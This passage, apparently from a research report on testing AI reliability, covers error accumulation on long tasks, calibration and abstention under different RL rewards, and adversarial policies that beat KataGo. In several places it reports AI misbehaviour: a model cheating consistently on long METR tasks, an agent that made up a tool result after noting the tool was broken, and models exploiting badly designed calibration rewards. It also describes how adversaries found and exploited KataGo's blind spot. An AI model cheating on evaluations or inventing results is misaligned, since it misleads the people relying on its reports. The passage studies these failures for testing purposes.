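Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a METR-style curve can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and proposes using repeated runs instead. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task. A constant hazard always produces this match. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be less risky than the first, so one two-hour run would succeed more often than two one-hour runs would both succeed.

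The method found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's records. In the older data, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. In the newer data, they suggested one for only three of five. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten strong models showed a clearly rising hazard. These results come from a single-author preprint and depend on several assumptions, including that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued. If long tasks are also harder per minute for an agent, its hazard would appear to rise for that reason.

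METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam analysed figures from real work inside two AI companies and estimated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A developer can't infer the success rate on a particular long job from the benchmark curve, and needs to run that job at several lengths.

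### Puzzles that get longer and puzzles that get harder

A 2025 dispute shows how easily a task's length is confused with its difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, their accuracy collapsed and they wrote much less. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the shorter output as suggesting that the models implicitly recognised they couldn't finish.

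One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and can't recover from errors would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12. This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

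*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test had confused limits on output with limits on reasoning, and that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, so at even ten tokens per move a full answer would exceed 300,000 tokens. In a preliminary test, models asked instead for a short program that prints the solution did very well, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models tested know the method, but not that they can carry out the moves themselves, which is where models had failed in the original test.

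*The Illusion of Thinking* answers that leaving out the larger River Crossing puzzles doesn't change its findings, because performance mostly collapsed with three pairs of travellers, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Output limits and accumulated slips can't easily explain this collapse. A model making independent slips would have to get about one move in 16 wrong to fail even half the time. The difficulty is presumably in choosing moves that break no rule. The reply's own comparison supports this, since each Hanoi move follows from a trivial rule while other puzzles require a choice among many moves.

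Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help on Tower of Hanoi or on a second puzzle, Checker Jumping. The models still had to carry out the steps, so they might have failed at that and not at planning.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test designed to measure execution alone. Models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond what was in the prompt.

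The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't make later turns wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of errors. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. A model that sees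 its own past mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it can't explain why half the perfect runs are lost within 15 turns. It matters most for agents that recover from their mistakes. The agent that has a 1% error rate and recovers from 90% of its errors completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. If its first error stays in the transcript, even after being repaired, and raises its later error rate to 5%, its success rate falls to about 80%.

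Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, even compared with smaller models that were almost perfect on the first turn. But in these experiments, self-conditioning was stronger in larger models. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, and they could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

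Developers train reasoning models with RL, so this is some of the more encouraging evidence that RL can keep one failure from causing others, but it comes from a task with simple, exact steps.

### How much of the error is inconsistent

Reasoning is itself a long sequence of steps, so it can go wrong in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from such inconsistency. They gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

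error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. For a single software test that an agent passes with probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the expected squared error, which is p. It is therefore 0 for an agent that never passes and 0.99 for one that fails once in 100 runs.

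Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on these tasks:

- GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Here they used a version of the decomposition based on the probabilities the model gives to each option.
- SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software and unit tests score the result.
- Questions about AI risk, such as how a model responds to being disconnected, both as multiple choice and with open answers. For open answers they could measure only variance, by comparing numerical representations of the texts.

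They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting where they could measure it. Part of the reason could be that models write more about harder questions. To check, they compared different attempts at the same question or task. Attempts longer than the median had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their average accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that extra length causes inconsistency, because a model may write more on attempts where it has already gone wrong.

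Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts. When o4-mini's answers on GPQA were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts.

As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Bias also fell faster than variance with the imitated optimiser, where larger models seemed to learn the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

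### Whether failures will resemble accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced models' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that training a system to pursue any fixed goal consistently takes considerable effort, and that small variations build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

This would be only partly reassuring, because an accident can do as much damage as the deliberate pursuit of a goal. An operator can catch inconsistent answers by asking again or taking a vote, but neither can undo an email that an agent has already sent.

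Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise even when a larger model reduces both. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 for each, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

The measure also describes only an agent's outcomes and doesn't show what it was aiming for. If an agent deliberately hid a mistake in one run out of 100 and behaved well in the others, almost all of that error would count as variance, even though the agent was pursuing a clear goal in that run. An agent could also pursue the same wrong goal by a different route each time, and so fail different software tests. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed skillfully and consistently.

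Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training objective and what people wanted. When such a mismatch exists, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, and they think their results make research on these mismatches more important.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example of consistent errors on long tasks. When METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several long tasks, so the cheating on those tasks was consistent rather than accidental. The evidence from *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore applies best to hard tasks where the score measures what people want.

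### Separating length, difficulty and recovery

A tester can build these distinctions into one experiment. For example, an agent could enter invoices in a ledger and keep a running total. The number of invoices sets the task's length, and the rules for each invoice set its difficulty, from plain amounts to discounts and foreign currencies. The tester gives the agent 20, 40, 80 and 160 invoices at each level of difficulty and repeats each combination many times. The entries have to depend on one another, since METR rightly treats 1,000 unrelated problems as 1,000 short tasks rather than one long task.

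If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs with 20 invoices, then under a constant hazard it should succeed in 81% of runs with 40, 66% with 80 and 43% with 160. With 100 runs at each length, the standard error is at most 5 points, so a success rate of 20% at 160 invoices would be strong evidence that the hazard rises during a run. The invoices are no harder in the longer runs, so harder steps can't be the cause. If success falls only when the invoices include foreign currencies, and falls even in short runs, that suggests the cause is harder steps.

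The tester then plants an error early in the history and lets the agent continue. The tester uses four histories to distinguish the possible causes of a later failure.

| History given to the agent | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Short and correct | Normal accuracy |
| Long and correct | The effect of length alone |
| Long, with an early error already corrected | Self-conditioning |
| Long, with the same error left in place | Whether the agent notices and repairs it |

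Planting errors also saves time. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, a tester needs about 5,000 steps to observe 50 natural errors, but can plant one in each of 50 runs. If the agent repairs 45 of them, the 95% interval for its recovery rate is roughly 78% to 97%. For a 100-step task with a 1% error rate, that implies a success rate between about 80% and 97%. The planted errors should come from the model's own earlier runs, because an artificial error may be easier to spot. They should include both failed calls that return an error message and silent errors, such as a plausible but wrong amount.

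An agent that misses silent errors may still be usable if something else checks its work. With a 1% error rate per invoice, it completes a block of 20 invoices correctly 82% of the time. If a reliable check follows each block and the agent redoes the ones that fail, 100 invoices take about 122 entries on average. This works only if the ledger can be restored and each new attempt can succeed independently of the last. An agent that misreads the same currency every time will fail every check, so the tester should record whether repeated attempts fail in the same way.

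## Testing whether the model recognises what it does not know

A check after each block of work helps only if it detects the errors, and a fallback starts only if the model or a monitor detects that the model can't handle the situation. This detection needs its own test, because a model can do a task well and still give no sign when it is about to fail.

### Where confidence comes from

Testers can get a confidence score for an answer in several ways, and each can fail on new inputs.

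- **Output probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a tester can average these over the answer. But a model that reasons in writing has usually settled on an answer before it states it, so the final tokens look almost certain even if the reasoning was wrong.
- **Stated confidence.** The model reports a number, such as 80%. Nothing makes this number accurate unless training rewarded accuracy.
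- **Agreement between attempts.** The tester asks several times and counts how often the same answer comes up. This detects inconsistent errors but not consistent ones.
- **Separate detectors.** A second model learns to predict errors from past successes and failures, or a monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data. Either may have learned nothing about a new kind of failure.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that show when comparing a model's repeated answers helps to catch errors. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, which a comparison would have flagged. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, both wrong. One of those answers must have come up at least five times, so a confidence score based on agreement would have given a wrong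 answer at least 50%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared the other methods in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, ranging from trivia to mathematics. In the table, lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better. Guessing gives a discrimination of 0.5.

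| Source of confidence | Calibration error: familiar | Unfamiliar | Discrimination: familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Simple detector on the model's internal state | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Separate language model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The model answered 63.0% of familiar questions and 53.9% of unfamiliar ones correctly. Its stated confidence scored the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

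The separate language model did well on familiar questions, but its calibration error more than tripled on unfamiliar ones. In a second experiment, with training on mathematics, its discrimination fell from 0.78 to 0.55. A developer who tested it only on familiar questions would have trusted it on questions where it was almost useless.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Rewards that grade answers only as right or wrong favour guessing on any hard question, as they did on the impossible tool tasks. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

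GRPO is an RL method that compares several answers to the same question. If correct answers score 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score 0, it makes abstaining less likely whenever a guess succeeds and never makes it more likely. Suppose eight attempts at a hard question produce one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky guess has an advantage of +2.6, while the wrong guesses and abstentions each have −0.4. If no guess succeeds, every advantage is zero.

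A penalty for errors can reverse this. With a penalty of c, the break-even chance of being right is again c/(1 + c). To set that level at a chosen confidence t, a developer solves c/(1 + c) = t, which gives

c = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this example, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average reward without a penalty | With a penalty of 3 |
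|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Abstaining still earns 0. In the group of eight attempts, the penalty lowers the mean reward to about −1.4, which gives the abstentions a positive advantage.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide suggested that a fair answer containing errors might still score higher than "I don't know". They propose stating the confidence threshold, t, and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each question. A tester could then raise t from 0.5 to 0.9 and see whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors.

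Models can begin to invent answers before any RL. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for a given kind of fact, a model trained only to predict text should be expected to have an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The result builds on the Good-Turing estimate.

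### Size, reasoning and unanswerable questions

These calculations show what a reward favours, but not how strongly a trained model responds to it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how 20 language models behave when a question has no definite answer. It drew more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, some with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. It also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

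A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The table shows some of the average results. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
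|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 after reasoning training (R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion, before RL | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion, after RL | 75% | 51% |
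| Tülu 3, 70 billion, before RL | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion, after RL | 79% | 66% |

Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger barely changed how often it abstained. Reasoning training lowered the abstention rates of two models by 20 and 28 percentage points, even though both became more accurate.

The evidence here against RL itself is weak. R1 Distill and s1.1 did not go through RL themselves; their developers trained them to imitate reasoning written by other models. The Tülu results isolate an RL stage, and there the rate fell by only one or two points. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through RL, abstained 66% of the time, about as often as the ordinary models. The large losses therefore come from the way these developers trained models to reason.

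When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain in their answers. The RL agent that noted a broken tool and then made up a result behaved the same way. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch some of these cases, but it would also raise more false alarms, especially with s1.1, whose training encouraged it to question itself.

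Instructions that described when to abstain raised the abstention rate without causing many more needless refusals. Results also varied by subject, from almost perfect abstention on a set of well-known unknowns to almost none on medical questions with missing patient details, so an average of 66% is a poor guide to any one use.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, though the Princeton audit found clearer progress in calibration than in discrimination.

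### The same RL with a different reward

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) changed what RL rewards but kept the method the same. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After ordinary RL, they almost never gave that reply. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B refused to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards.

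In another run, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Refusing one of these earned a reward of 1, a correct answer to an ordinary problem still earned 1, and everything else earned 0. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused after training.

| Model | Word problems: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable |
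|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

After a tenth of the problems were changed, the three larger models went from almost always guessing to often refusing, which is strong evidence that the reward matters more than RL itself. The refusals carried over from mathematics to factual questions, but all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored 100%. Song and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics, where most losses were 5 points or less but some reached 10.

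Strict scoring of refusals may explain part of the drop after ordinary RL, and could help explain why the RL stage looks so much more harmful here than in the Tülu models. Song and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, whereas *AbstentionBench* accepted any clear caveat.

The mix of problems also sets a hidden threshold. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and q the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q, so refusing pays when

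q < u/(1 − u)

A model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones should therefore refuse when its chance of success is below 11% if 10% of problems are unanswerable, and below 43% if 30% are. If 50% are, it should always refuse. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% when Song and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems to 50%. The smallest model began to refuse reliably only once the share reached 30%.

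The training labels also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable. Such errors can reward a model for giving up on problems it could solve.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues rewarded the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. If the model gives confidence c, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

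R = y − (c − y)²

If the model states confidence c, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Overstating or understating confidence lowers this average, and so does choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

Without the separate reward for correctness, the highest average reward for an answer with probability p of being correct would be −p(1 − p). An honest attempt with a 50% chance of being correct would then earn −0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. If the confidence term has weight k, the average reward for calibrated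 confidence is p − kp(1 − p), which always rises with p only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, an honest attempt with a 25% chance of being correct would earn −0.125 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues report that models trained on realistic data with badly designed rewards learn to exploit them on some questions.

This reward is closely related to the penalty rule. Suppose training draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and the model abstains, for a reward of 0, if c is below t. Otherwise a correct answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t, which keeps the penalty at t/(1 − t) times the reward. Averaged over all thresholds, a correct answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², as in Damani and colleagues' formula. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward this way. An operator can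 choose the threshold after training to suit the application.

To find out how much of the improvement came from the reward, Damani and colleagues also varied whether the model analysed its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence.

| Training and prompt | Calibration error: familiar | Unfamiliar | Accuracy: familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.53 | 0.40 | 39.7% | 53.3% |
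| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 62.3% | 52.6% |
| Calibration reward, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 62.1% | 56.2% |

RL with one reward left the model badly overconfident, while RL with another made it almost perfectly calibrated on familiar questions, with nearly the same accuracy. Asking the model for an analysis improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. Discrimination, or how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was almost the same on unfamiliar questions (0.68) as on familiar ones (0.69).

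An error of 0.21 is still large. If it were all overconfidence, a model with 56% accuracy would have an average stated confidence of about 77%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. The result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a different method and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B.

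### Detecting a shift without knowing how to respond

A robot can detect unfamiliar conditions very well and still lack a suitable response to them. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) studied a simulated walking figure whose controller receives only camera images. The test made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. A separate, fixed image model turned recent images into a list of numbers, and the detector measured how far these were from their usual values.

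The detector caught more than 95% of cases at every changed weight when its alarm was set to go off in 5% of normal cases. These weights included torsos four, six and eight times heavier, which Zhao had not used to set it up. But the controller's total reward with the heavier torsos was about 26, compared with more than 900 after changes in friction or damping that it handled well. The best correction added 5 to 8 points. Retraining the controller directly lowered its normal performance by 20 to 50 points, and applying one correction everywhere lowered it by 410.

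An alarm shows that conditions have changed, but not which joint should move differently, in which direction or by how much. If it is safe to stop, the alarm alone is enough for the robot to do so.

Detection was also less reliable when Zhao weakened the figure's motors. A simpler rule, which assigned each state to the nearest known condition, classified 46% of these cases as normal, although the reward had fallen to about 62. It also classified 99% of cases with altered friction as normal, which was appropriate because the figure still walked well. Zhao's study is a single-author preprint that covers two simulated bodies, so its near-perfect detection rates may not hold for a real robot.

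The unfamiliarity of a situation also does not always predict whether a model will fail in it, as the block-pushing tests showed. In San Francisco, a detector that checked one junction at a time might have found nothing unusual.

### Testing for missed gaps and needless refusals

A useful test contains several kinds of case. For a program that calculates drug doses from patient records, they might be as follows.

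| Kind of case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and answerable | A complete record in the usual layout | Give the dose |
| Unanswerable | A record without the patient's weight | Ask for the weight |
| Unfamiliar but answerable | A complete record in a new hospital's layout | Give the dose if it would be right, otherwise stop |
| A different kind of gap | A record with two conflicting weights | Point out the conflict |

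The tester sets the confidence threshold using only the familiar and unanswerable cases. If a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty rule gives a threshold of 95%. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, so the tester may instead choose the threshold that produces an acceptable rate of needless refusals, such as 5%. The threshold then stays fixed for the other two kinds of case, because adjusting it again would hide the failure the test is meant to find.

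For each answerable case, the tester also records the answer the program would have given if it had not refused. A refusal is needless if that answer was right. The program misses a gap if it answers a question that has no answer, or gives a wrong dose for an unfamiliar record. The tester reports the rates of needless refusals and missed gaps for each kind of case, because a program could avoid missing any gaps by refusing every case. With 300 cases of each kind, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

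These rates must then be applied to the mix of cases expected in use. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records contain a gap, and the detector catches 95% of the gaps but also stops on 5% of the records without one. It catches 190 gaps, misses 10 and stops needlessly 490 times, so only 28% of its stops are justified. Staff who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss alarms without checking them. If the detector catches only 54% of a new kind of gap, the detection rate of Zhao's simpler rule when the motors weakened, it misses 92 of the 200. Users can't be relied on to notice the missed gaps, because people often accepted wrong answers in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues.

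Developers who use RL can run the same test on the model before RL, after RL with a right-or-wrong reward, and after RL with a reward for abstaining or for calibrated confidence. If the model misses more gaps after the first kind of reward and fewer after the second, the right-or-wrong reward is causing the misses, and the developer can change it. If the model misses fewer gaps when weights are missing but not when they conflict, it has learned to recognise one kind of gap, and the next training run needs to include more kinds.

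## Searching for the situations in which strong models still collapse

A hand-built test checks only for the failures its author thought of, and random sampling rarely finds the others. A targeted search repeatedly changes a situation and keeps the changes that make the model do worse, so it can reach combinations that random sampling would almost never produce.

### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponent

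In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by enclosing it. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself, a form of RL called self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

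In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

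The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Once KataGo was patched with a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

A new adversary trained against the patched program exposed a deeper weakness. The adversary makes a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but misses the danger. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture, so a fallback triggered by low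 confidence would start too late.

The table shows how often this adversary beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching about 2,400 times as much lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points, and a move then takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. More search probably helps so little because it relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in all of them, looking further ahead repeats the error until the search reaches the capture itself.

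The adversary loses to amateur Go players, and its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Average opponents and the worst opponent

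Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. The exploitability of a strategy π is

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the average result that an opponent σ gets against π, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

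An ordinary rating averages over typical opponents, so a program can have an excellent rating and still lose badly to the opponent best able to exploit it. A search for such opponents gives only a lower bound on the program's exploitability, meaning its worst-case loss, because a better adversary may exist. A search that fails to beat the program therefore doesn't prove it safe.

Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place, although idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The program constantly faces an opponent looking for a way to win, but both sides in KataGo's self-play share the same network. If that network misjudges rings, neither side has a reason to build or attack one, and further games produce few examples that would correct the error. Similarly, the CoinRun agent never saw a coin anywhere but at the end of the level during training.

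### What happened when developers trained defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring was already forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training an adversary against the program and then the program against the adversary. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network learned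 a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

All three defences failed against adversaries trained to beat them. The table shows results at high levels of search. The result for the December 2023 version comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
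|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The program from the nine rounds shows that retesting against the same adversaries can be misleading. With enough search, it lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a ring. The different rings look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program's training evidently didn't carry over from one to the next.

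The vision transformer even lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The convolutional network therefore can't be the only cause, and self-play remains a likely one, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, where the undefended KataGo had lost almost every game. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. In their nine rounds, the search for attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. They therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

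KataGo now trains transformer models, according to a September 2026 update on its training site. Given the results for the vision transformer, this change alone is no reason to expect that the weakness has gone.

Even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a handicap to beat KataGo in normal play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won 2–1 in July 2026, after studying the program for months and receiving two stones. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. But an expert who knew about the ring could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and win.

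Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect them to be unusually robust: an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and making a program harder to exploit need not make it worse at the game. Many real tasks offer none of these advantages.

### A route planner that fails after a detour

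Some gaps can appear without an opponent, as when a driver happens to meet a closed road. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how closed roads affect a model that has learned a city only from directions. They trained language-model-style networks on routes through a Manhattan street network with 4,580 intersections. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and some from random walks.

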